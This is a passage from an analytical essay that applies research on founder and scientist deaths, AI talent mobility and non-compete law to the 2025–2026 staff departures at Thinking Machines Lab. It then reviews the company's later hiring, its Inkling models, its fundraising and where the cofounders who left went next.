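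Even in a large sample, start-ups that lose people may differ in other ways from those that don't, so economists look for departures unrelated to how the company was doing. Unexpected deaths come closest. Economists pair each company where somebody died with a similar company where nobody did, and compare how they change. If the two grew at the same rate before the death and at different rates afterwards, the death is probably the reason.

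### Founders and early employees in the United States

The largest study of this kind is *Early Joiners and Startup Performance* by Choi, Goldschlag and colleagues (2023). They used US Census records on start-ups founded between 1990 and 2015, and counted everyone who worked at a company in its first year as part of the initial team. They defined "founders" as the three best-paid people among those present from the beginning (or, in a business with a single owner, the owner and the two best-paid employees), and the rest of the initial team as "early joiners".

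In about 25,000 of these start-ups, one member of the initial team died at age 60 or younger within six years of the firm's opening. Choi and colleagues matched each start-up with a "twin" of the same age, industry, state and legal form. The twins also had about as many initial team members still at work, and their average age was about the same. The two groups had been growing at similar rates before the deaths.

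The table shows the average change over the following five years compared with the twins. Companies that closed are counted as having no staff or revenue. A "small team" had at most five initial members still at the company. The percentages for small and larger teams were calculated from the study's regression estimates.

| Who died | Staff numbers | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Founder, all companies | −25% | −29% |
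| Founder, small team | −28% | −32% |
| Founder, larger team | −11% | −9% |
| Early joiner, all companies | −6% | −6% |
| Early joiner, small team | −10% | −9% |
| Early joiner, larger team | −3% | −4% |

Much of the damage from a founder's death came from companies closing. A founder's death raised the chance of closing within a year by 26 percentage points, compared with 2 points for an early joiner's death. Companies that lost a member of the initial team still hadn't caught up ten years later. Those that lost someone hired in the second year shrank at first, but after five years there was no clear effect.

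Choi and colleagues think early staff matter because they carry "organization capital", meaning the routines and unwritten know-how a company builds up at the start. Several of their results fit this. The damage from losing an early joiner was about twice as large in industries that sell mainly to other businesses, where relationships with particular customers matter more, and it was also larger in industries that employ more graduates. Grief among colleagues is a less likely explanation, since it should fade within ten years and shouldn't depend on the dead person's earnings, as the damage did. However, the effects were no larger in high-tech industries than elsewhere, so the study gives no reason to think technology companies are especially fragile.

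By these definitions, nearly all of Murati's 42 would count as initial team members, but at most three as founders. The companies studied were on average a little under a year and a half old, about the same age as Thinking Machines Lab in early 2026. They were much smaller, with an average of 16 employees at the time of the death, compared with roughly 100 at Thinking Machines Lab in January. The rows for larger teams are therefore the most relevant. If the damage keeps shrinking as teams grow, losing one typical engineer from a staff of 100 would have a barely noticeable effect.

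But the study included only companies with a single such death, and nobody has tested whether the losses from several departures compound. It therefore can't give a sensible estimate for Thinking Machines Lab. Compounding the larger-team figures would leave the company with about 46% fewer staff than it would otherwise have had, if the three cofounders who had left by May counted as founders and the other ten leavers as early joiners. The total loss could be smaller if each person's share of the know-how is small, or larger if several people who understood the same system leave together. The company went on hiring quickly, but it might have hired faster without the exits.

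### Founders in Norway

Becker and Hvide (2015), in *Do Entrepreneurs Matter?*, did a similar study of Norwegian founders who had owned more than half of their company at the start. Such a founder had died at 205 of the 16,127 companies by the end of 2010. After the death, these companies were twice as likely to go bankrupt as their matched controls. Earlier business trouble is unlikely to explain this, because they had looked no weaker than the controls before the death. After four or five years, the group showed no sign of catching up with the controls, counting companies that had closed. The effects were larger in industries with highly educated founders and heavy spending on research.

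The published version, *Entrepreneur Death and Startup Performance* (2022), covers nearly 1,500 deaths. It draws on 73,000 companies and counts as an entrepreneur anyone who owned at least 10% at the start, according to Monash Business School's *Can a company survive the sudden death of an entrepreneur?* Small start-ups suffered mainly by closing. Larger ones mostly survived, but their sales were about 60% lower on average.

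The "larger" companies behind that figure were probably still quite small, so it is less alarming for a company like Murati's than it may seem. In the 2015 version, companies in the second-largest fifth had five to eight employees. Becker and Hvide found no effect in the largest fifth, perhaps because those companies varied so much.

The researchers also checked whether the damage came simply from a sudden change of leader. When a chief executive died, the company suffered much more if that person had founded it than if the owners had hired them from outside. Monash Business School reports that founders who only put in money mattered less than those who worked in the business. Murati, the founder who runs Thinking Machines Lab, is still there, so the Norwegian results are better evidence of what would happen if she left than of what happened when Tulloch, Zoph and Metz did. Those three did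 work in the business, but it isn't public whether any of them owned as much as 10%.

Becker and Hvide also cite a contrasting study, in which Steven Kaplan and colleagues followed 156 fast-growing companies from their first venture funding to their stock market listing. Almost none changed their line of business, but their managers changed quite often. The study shows that a start-up with plenty of investors' money can change many of its managers and still do well. Because all 156 companies succeeded, it can't show how many others failed after losing their managers.

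### The colleagues of star scientists

Investors valued the laboratory at $12 billion before it had a product, so sales and staff numbers are poor measures of it. A more relevant measure is whether the researchers who stayed do worse work without those who left. The closest evidence is *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008), a study of 112 eminent US life scientists who died suddenly while still active in research.

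They followed 5,267 of these scientists' coauthors, all at medical schools, and compared them with similar coauthors of stars who hadn't died. The coauthors' output, weighted by the standing of the journals, fell by 5% to 8% and didn't recover. The average star had 47 such coauthors, who together lost about as much output as two to four of them would normally produce, in addition to the loss of the star's own work.

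Losing a teammate's skills doesn't explain much of this. Coauthors who had worked with the star often or recently were not clearly worse off than the others, and links to the people who award research grants made no clear difference either. The fall was steeper for people working on closely related topics and for coauthors of the most cited stars. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that the coauthors had lost a source of ideas. If the same is true in companies, Zoph's exit would have most hurt those working on post-training, his specialty, whether or not they were on his projects.

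The decline became statistically clear only three or four years after the death. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that the coauthors were still using the star's last ideas, and that many didn't need a new grant until then. AI research moves faster and a company doesn't depend on grant cycles, but some of the harm to Thinking Machines Lab may still not be visible in 2026.

A star scientist's death can also make room for others. The blog post *Azoulay on Star Scientists* (2015) quotes a later study in which Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin found that collaborators published far fewer papers in the star's field after the death, while everyone else published 8% more. The additional papers were unusually likely to be highly cited, and many came from scientists who were new to the field. Something similar could happen inside a company if its new recruits try approaches the previous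 leaders would have rejected. The comparison is loose, though, because the newcomers in the study were mostly independent academics who didn't need anyone's permission.

### How a move to a rival differs from a death

Unlike an employee's death, a departure can give a competitor what the employee knew. Joshua Gross helped build Tinker, and The Next Web reports that he now leads engineering teams in Meta's superintelligence division. Even if he took no documents, he knows which designs worked and which wasted months.

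A resignation, unlike a death, may also make colleagues wonder what the leaver knows about the company's prospects. This can start a "worker run" of the kind Hoffmann and Vladimirov describe.

Choi and colleagues found that the early staff who leave ordinary start-ups tend to have earned the least in their previous jobs. Meta and OpenAI were trying to hire people who had been well paid. The death of an early employee did more damage when that person had been well paid before joining, so losing somebody like Tulloch was probably worse than losing the average early joiner.

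Other differences make a move less harmful than a death. Someone who resigns can hand over their work, and the employer can prepare. Murati named Soumith Chintala as the new chief technology officer on the day she fired Zoph. People who leave are also more likely than those who die to be people the company is better off without, or to disagree with its plans so strongly that keeping them would slow everyone down. Murati would presumably put Zoph in that group.

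Money is the hardest difference to judge. Few of the companies in these studies could have had anything like $2 billion, so most had to replace people on ordinary salaries. Thinking Machines Lab could offer far more, and it hired well over 100 people in its first 15 months. If Choi and colleagues are right about organisation capital, though, money can't replace everything the company lost, because a new recruit wasn't there when it was working out how to do things. But the company was so young that a capable recruit may have been able to learn most of that know-how from the 29 founding team members who stayed.

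Hiring replacements probably limited the disruption from most of the engineers' departures to a few months. The cofounders are harder to replace, and rivals hired them largely for what they knew. Choi and colleagues leave voluntary departures to future research, so this judgement rests on indirect evidence.

### AI researchers who change employers

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 follow AI researchers from job to job. They are mostly about the researchers and the companies that hire them, so they are more useful for judging what Meta and OpenAI gained than what Thinking Machines Lab lost.

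*Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) traced the moves of AI staff between listed companies from 2010 to 2022. It gave a company a high score if it hired many people from companies that were also popular destinations. Companies whose score jumped were afterwards worth about 10% more than similar companies whose score didn't. Their revenue rose too, but the effect on profits was unclear.

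This fits the idea that hiring from good employers brings in valuable knowledge. But as Li and colleagues acknowledge, a company with improving prospects attracts both researchers and investors, so the new staff may not have caused the rise. The study also covers only listed companies, so it excludes Thinking Machines Lab and OpenAI.

They also found that leading positions in the market for AI staff don't last. In the United States, about 27% of the companies in the top tenth dropped out of it each year, compared with less than 10% for other kinds of staff. A laboratory that loses its appeal to researchers may therefore regain it, and the laboratories that hired its staff may lose theirs.

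*Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) linked the publications of 42,000 AI researchers to US Census pay records. Those who left universities for industry published 65% fewer papers a year, obtained 530% more patents and earned 63% more than similar researchers who changed jobs within academia. The rise in moves to industry came mainly from young researchers joining companies that were at least 20 years old and had at least 1,000 employees, which now describes Meta but not OpenAI.

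*The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* also finds that people who join top technology companies publish less, and estimates that about 1,000 fewer AI papers are published each year as a result. According to the survey *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026), Jurowetzki and colleagues (2025) found that researchers' published work becomes less novel and less cited the longer they stay in industry. Companies may keep their best work secret, so this doesn't mean the researchers get worse.

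Murati's staff moved from one company to another, so their output may not have changed as much. The move more likely changed who can use their work. Thinking Machines Lab had promised to publish much of its research and code, while Meta did not release the weights of Muse Spark, the first model from its superintelligence division, as The Next Web notes.

The promise to publish may also have made the staff easier to poach. *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* compares researchers whose papers were accepted at a leading AI conference with similar researchers whose papers were rejected. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to a top technology company within one to three years by 2 to 6 percentage points. But most of Murati's senior researchers were already well known, so a few more papers would have made little difference to them.

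### Non-compete clauses

A non-compete clause in an employment contract bars someone from working for a competitor for a set time after leaving. California courts refuse to enforce nearly all such clauses, so Zoph could go straight to OpenAI. Employees still may not take trade secrets with them, but they may use their general skills and experience.

The main exception is for owners who sell their share of a business. If Murati had accepted Meta's offer, Meta could probably have made the cofounders sign enforceable non-competes as part of the sale. Instead, Meta hired Tulloch as an ordinary employee, without that protection, and within a year he was leaving for Anthropic.

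Courts in Britain will enforce a non-compete if they think it is reasonable, and Google DeepMind has used paid ones there. California law didn't give Thinking Machines Lab that option, although paying all 13 leavers for a year at $450,000, the median salary in its visa filings, would have cost only about $6 million.

Two well-known studies suggest that non-compete rules affect how often people change jobs. In *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (2009), Matt Marx, Deborah Strumsky and Lee Fleming studied what happened after Michigan repealed its ban on non-competes, apparently by accident, in a 1985 reform of its competition law. They used patent records to see when inventors changed employers, and compared Michigan with other states that still didn't enforce the clauses. Moves in Michigan fell by about 8% relative to those states, and by more among inventors with narrow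 specialties or skills mainly useful to their current employer.

Bruce Fallick, Charles Fleischman and James Rebitzer found in *Job-Hopping in Silicon Valley* (2006) that college-educated men in the computer industry changed employers more often in Silicon Valley than in computer clusters outside California. Rates in other Californian clusters were similar, which points to state law as part of the reason. But Californians in other industries changed employers no more often than people elsewhere, even though the same law covers them. The law seems to matter mostly where rivals are already keen to hire each other's staff.

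An 8% reduction would have meant about one fewer departure among the 13. The Michigan figure is an average over all inventors, including those who had never signed a non-compete, so a strict clause in every contract might have kept more people. But few of those inventors probably had offers like Meta's. Someone expecting tens of millions of dollars a year might wait out the clause, especially on full pay, and Meta could wait too.

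Enforceable non-competes would also have made it much harder to start Thinking Machines Lab, since nearly two-thirds of its launch team had worked at OpenAI. With a twelve-month clause, Murati couldn't have launched a competitor until September 2025, two months after she announced her $2 billion seed round.

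## What happened next to the company and to those who left

Between January and November 2026, Thinking Machines Lab grew by at least half, released four AI models and negotiated to raise $5 billion. That is a strong record for a company that had just lost half its cofounders, but it is weak evidence that the losses did no harm, because the company might have done even better if they had stayed.

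### Hiring

The company seems to have hired faster while it was losing people than it had before. It announced 29 employees in February 2025, and had roughly 100 in January 2026 and over 150 in May. It grew by six or seven people a month over the first eleven months, and by about twelve a month over the next four. At least nine members of the founding team left in those four months, so the company must have hired around 60 people to grow by about 50.

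The most prominent recruit was Soumith Chintala, who joined from Meta in November 2025, a month after Andrew Tulloch had left Thinking Machines for Meta. Chintala was therefore already on staff when Murati fired Barret Zoph, and he replaced Zoph as chief technology officer in January 2026. The American Bazaar wrongly reports that he left Meta in 2026 to take that job.

Chintala, however, is known for PyTorch, while Zoph specialized in post-training. The company still had John Schulman, so it didn't lose all of its senior post-training people.

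xAI was another source of recruits. The Information names Meta and Thinking Machines Lab as employers that hired staff during the exodus after the SpaceX takeover. In March, xAI had itself hired Devendra Chaplot from Murati's founding team. Murati's company was losing people to its rivals and recruiting from them in the same year.

The models the company has released since the departures are better evidence than its headcount of whether it replaced the skills it lost. The headcount can't show this because it counts a new recruiter the same as a new researcher, and there doesn't seem to be a public breakdown of the new staff by job or experience.

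### Models released since the exits

In 2025, the company released one product, Tinker. In May 2026, it previewed unfinished versions of what it calls interaction models, which listen to a user and respond at the same time. It then released four models in just over four months. The table gives their scores on the Intelligence Index, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis calculates from several tests. Parameters are a model's weights.

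| Date in 2026 | Model | Total parameters | Index score at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 July | Inkling | 975 billion | 41 |
| 30 July | Inkling Small | 276 billion | 40 |
| About 5 November | Inkling 2 Small | 594 billion | 31 |
| 20 November | Inkling 2 Mini | 26.4 billion | 20 |

The scores seem to fall because the July and November figures are on different scales. When the company launched Inkling 2 Small, it wrote that a score of 31 "far surpasses" those of its previous models, which had scored 40 and 41 in July. Artificial Analysis must have made the index harder between July and November.

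#### Inkling

Thinking Machines Lab reported in *Inkling* (2026) that it had trained its Inkling model from scratch on 45 trillion tokens, which are small pieces of text, images, audio and video. The company acknowledged that Inkling was not the strongest model available and recommended it mainly as a base for fine-tuning.

Inkling was the best open-weight model from an American laboratory when it came out, according to Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines has released Inkling, the new leading U.S. open weights model* (2026). It scored higher than Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra (38), Google's Gemma 4 31B (29) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b (24). Some Chinese open-weight models were ahead of it, including GLM-5.2 (51) and MiniMax-M3 (44), according to Artificial Analysis' *Inkling Small lands within a point of Inkling* (2026).

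The American title means less than it may seem to, since OpenAI and Google keep their strongest models closed. Design Arena offers a fairer comparison with closed models, because people there judge pairs of web apps without knowing which model built them. Thinking Machines Lab reported that Inkling had a rating of 1257, level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and three points behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The leader, Claude Sonnet 5, had 1333. On the usual scale for such ratings, a 76-point gap means judges would prefer Inkling's app to the leader's about 39% of the time. The company chose to publish this result, so it is probably one of Inkling's better ones.

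Inkling's architecture also drew on DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model from a Chinese laboratory, and the company used another, Kimi K2.5, to generate some of the post-training data. Using these models may have made up for some of the experience lost when Zoph and his colleagues left, although the company might have done the same if they had stayed.

The people who left probably deserve some credit for Inkling too. Most of them had worked at the company for nearly a year, and a model of this size depends on software and data that take months to prepare. Inkling was released only six months after the January exits. The second generation came out ten months after them, so it is better evidence of what the remaining and newer staff could do.

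#### The second generation

Inkling 2 Small is small only by the company's standards. It has more than twice as many parameters as Inkling Small, so some of the improvement may come from its size. The Tribune, an Indian newspaper, reported on 6 November that the company credits changes at every stage of training, including more efficient pre-training and a large run of reinforcement learning on hundreds of thousands of long coding tasks.

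Reinforcement learning is part of post-training, where the company had lost some of its best-known people. The Azoulay study of dead scientists' coauthors suggested that Zoph's exit would hurt his fellow specialists most. If the company's account is right, it still ran a large post-training project without him.

But the company also said that Inkling 2 Small wasn't fully tuned for conversation, formatted text badly, used too many forward slashes, wrote at too much length and was oversensitive to questions about mental health. The list is at least believable, since a company has little reason to invent faults in its own product. The post-training team at OpenAI had worked on this kind of conversational behavior for ChatGPT, so the faults could be a sign of missing expertise, but they could equally be the result of concentrating on coding.

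Inkling 2 Mini was the best received. The Spanish technology site Xataka called it surprisingly good, after finding none of the earlier Inkling models especially notable. The model passes each piece of text through the same layers several times, which gives it the equivalent of 48 layers without the memory needed to store them all. It therefore fits in about 20 GB and can run on a well-equipped personal computer.

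According to Xataka, it matched Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B on the Intelligence Index. It wrote 38% more tokens to do so, but needed about 2.8 times less computation. Xataka also made clear that it was no match for the leading closed models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2. (The site dates the release to 5 November, probably by confusing it with Inkling 2 Small. Artificial Analysis dates it to 20 November.)

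By the end of the year, the company was making respectable open-weight models, though they were still well behind the closed models of the laboratories that had hired its staff. The company would probably have been behind those laboratories even if its whole founding team had stayed, because it had far less money.

### Raising money

In late 2025 the company began trying to raise money at a valuation of about $50 billion, but it failed. Its next known investment came from Nvidia, which had already taken part in the seed round. Thinking Machines Lab (2026) announced on 10 March that Nvidia had made a "significant investment", but didn't give the amount. The company also agreed to install at least one gigawatt of Nvidia's next AI systems, called Vera Rubin, which is about the output of a large nuclear reactor.

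About eight members of the founding team had left or were leaving by the day of the announcement, so Nvidia knew about most of the losses when it decided to invest. But Nvidia also sells the chips that Thinking Machines Lab needs, and some of the money it invests is likely to come back as orders. It can therefore gain from a deal that wouldn't make sense for an investor who only owned the shares.

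The agreement was also likely to ease any shortage of computing power, which Kahn and Goldman had suggested as a reason for people to leave. But the company didn't expect the new systems until early 2027, too late to help with any of the four models or to change the minds of those who left in the spring.

#### The $40 billion round

Talks on a much larger round became public on 3 September. The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions* first reported that the company wanted at least $1 billion, at a valuation of at least $40 billion before the new money. Accel, another investor from the seed round, was in talks to lead. The Information later revised the amount to between $5 billion and $6 billion, about half of it from Nvidia. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise*, says that most other outlets had copied the first version and never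 corrected it.

Dina also cites an X post by the reporter, Amir Efrati, saying that the details came from Andreessen Horowitz, which had described the talks to its own investors. The firm led Thinking Machines' seed round, so it had a reason to present the company's progress favourably. But it could exaggerate only so far, because its investors would eventually learn the real terms.

In early November, Business Insider reported that the company expected to close the round that month, raising $5 billion at a pre-money valuation of $40 billion. The Russian technology site iXBT summarised the report in *Инвесторы удвоили ставку на Thinking Machines Lab* (2026), adding that the company and Accel had both declined to comment. No one seems to have announced by early December that the round had closed, so the terms could still change.

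If the round closes on these terms, the company will be worth $45 billion including the new money, and the new shares will make up a ninth of it. The pre-money valuation is more than three times the company's $12 billion valuation in the seed round. Investors in the seed round seemed to be paying only for the people, and by November at least a third of the founding team had left. That the price rose anyway suggests the founding team is no longer most of what investors are paying for.

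By then the company could offer investors revenue and products as well as its staff. According to Cadena 3's *Accel busca liderar una ronda de financiamiento de $1.000 millones*, an Argentine report on the September talks, it had annual revenue of more than $100 million, up from none at the time of the seed round. It earns money from its Inkling model by charging customers for the computing they use to adapt it on Tinker. Joshua Gross, who helped build Tinker, was at Meta by September, but the company kept the product.

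But a $40 billion valuation is 400 times revenue of $100 million a year, so investors were mostly paying for what they hoped the company would become. Those hopes may have had more to do with AI in general than with this company. iXBT interprets the round as a sign that investors are willing to make huge bets on leading laboratories even while those laboratories fight over staff. It also expects investors to watch whether Murati can keep the rest of her team.

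The $40 billion figure also calls for caution because the two investors named in the reports, Accel and Nvidia, already owned shares in the company. They know it better than outsiders do, which makes their interest more meaningful, but a higher price also raises the paper value of their existing shares. An offer from a new investor to lead the round would be stronger evidence.

#### What the lower valuation cost

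The valuation is still a fifth below the $50 billion the company wanted a year earlier. This matters less than it might seem. Suppose the $50 billion was also a pre-money figure and the company had raised the same $5 billion:

- At $50 billion, the new investors would have received 5 ÷ 55 = 9.1% of the company.
- At $40 billion, they would receive 5 ÷ 45 = 11.1%.

The difference is 2% of the company, worth about $0.9 billion at the new price. The delay may have cost more, because the company had to pay for staff and computing power for most of 2026 without that $5 billion. Nvidia's investment in March must have covered some of the gap.

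The January exits can't have caused all of this, because the fundraising was already in trouble by then. But Tulloch had left in October, before the trouble began, and nobody outside the talks knows how much his exit worried investors.

### Where the leavers went next

All three cofounders who had left by May changed employers again within a year.

| Cofounder | Time at Thinking Machines Lab | First destination | Time there | Next employer |
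|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulloch | About 9 months | Meta | About 11 months | Anthropic, reportedly |
| Zoph | 11 months or more | OpenAI | Less than 8 months | Google DeepMind |
| Metz | 11 months or more | OpenAI | About 7 months | Meta |

Zoph announced his move to Google DeepMind on 26 August. The Singaporean broadcaster CNA reports that he was vice president of research at OpenAI and would have the same title at DeepMind. DeepMind was in the middle of a reorganisation. Demis Hassabis had stepped aside as its chief executive that month, and Google was moving some teams out of the laboratory.

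Tulloch's next job is less certain. Neither Anthropic nor Meta had confirmed the Wall Street Journal's report when TNW covered the story, and his website still listed him at Meta. No outlet had reported his reasons.

These second departures make it less likely that something specific to Thinking Machines Lab drove the three men away. Zoph and Metz stayed at OpenAI for less time than they had worked for Murati, even though OpenAI could offer them a famous product and shares that were much easier to sell. Tulloch stayed at Meta only about two months longer than he had at Thinking Machines Lab, whatever Meta paid him. People with so many choices of employer may not stay anywhere for long.

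However, none of the three returned to Murati's company when they moved again. Zoph could hardly have gone back after being dismissed, but the other two had left on better terms. Each of them chose a much larger laboratory, which suggests that a start-up still had trouble competing for them even when it had models, revenue and the prospect of a $40 billion valuation.

The moves also spread what the three knew. Since leaving, they have between them worked for OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind, and Anthropic will be the fourth if the Journal is right. Each further move probably does little damage to Thinking Machines Lab, because knowledge of its 2025 plans was getting old by the following autumn. Meta and OpenAI got less than a year of work from some of their most prominent recruits.

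Anyone who left with vested shares after the one-year cliff has also gained from the company's recovery, although the people who stayed did the work that raised the price. The engineer in the invented example owned $10 million of equity after her first year, when investors valued the company at $12 billion. At $40 billion, her stake would be worth about $33 million, or somewhat less after accounting for the shares Nvidia received in March.

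The three cofounders may not be typical of the 14 known leavers, because reporters follow famous researchers closely and an engineer's job change can go unreported. Lilian Weng had been back at OpenAI for only about four months by early December, too short a time to compare her with the others.

### Whether the company would have done better with them

Thinking Machines Lab may have replaced what it lost. The company hired several people for every one who left, its models improved through the year, and investors were discussing a much higher price than they had paid for the original team. The main reason for doubt is that a young company with $2 billion should achieve more in its second year than in its first. Thinking Machines had only Tinker before the exits and four models after them, which is roughly what one would expect even if the departures had slowed the work considerably.

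The other interpretation is that the company would have released its models sooner and raised more money if everyone had stayed. The January exits shook several investors, the $50 billion round never happened, and Weng described a stressful rush to finish Inkling with few cofounders left to share the work. But laboratories often rush to finish models, and the three men who left in January had disagreed with Murati about the company's direction for months. If they had stayed, the quarrel might have delayed Inkling more than their absence did.

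The evidence fits both interpretations. Economists who study founders' deaths compare each affected company with a similar "twin", but Thinking Machines Lab has no such match. Few other start-ups have raised billions before releasing a product, and those that have, such as Safe Superintelligence, have also lost people.

Any of several other changes in 2026 could have hidden the effect of the departures. The company received money from Nvidia, other laboratories published open-weight models that it could learn from, and investors seem to have remained eager to back AI companies. If the departures had delayed Inkling by three months, for example, from April to July, outsiders could not have told from the release dates, even though such a delay would matter a great deal to a laboratory trying to catch up with its rivals.

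The case for a delay would be much stronger if the company had planned in September 2025, before the first exits, to release Inkling the following spring. The closest public equivalent to such a plan is the one for models and a voice assistant that The Decoder reported after the January exits. The company has released the models, and the interaction models it previewed in May could be the basis for the assistant. But that plan dates from after Zoph had left, so the company may already have lowered its ambitions.

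Some investors presumably considered the company in late 2025 and again the following autumn, and they would know how much the departures affected what they were willing to pay. None seems to have discussed it publicly.
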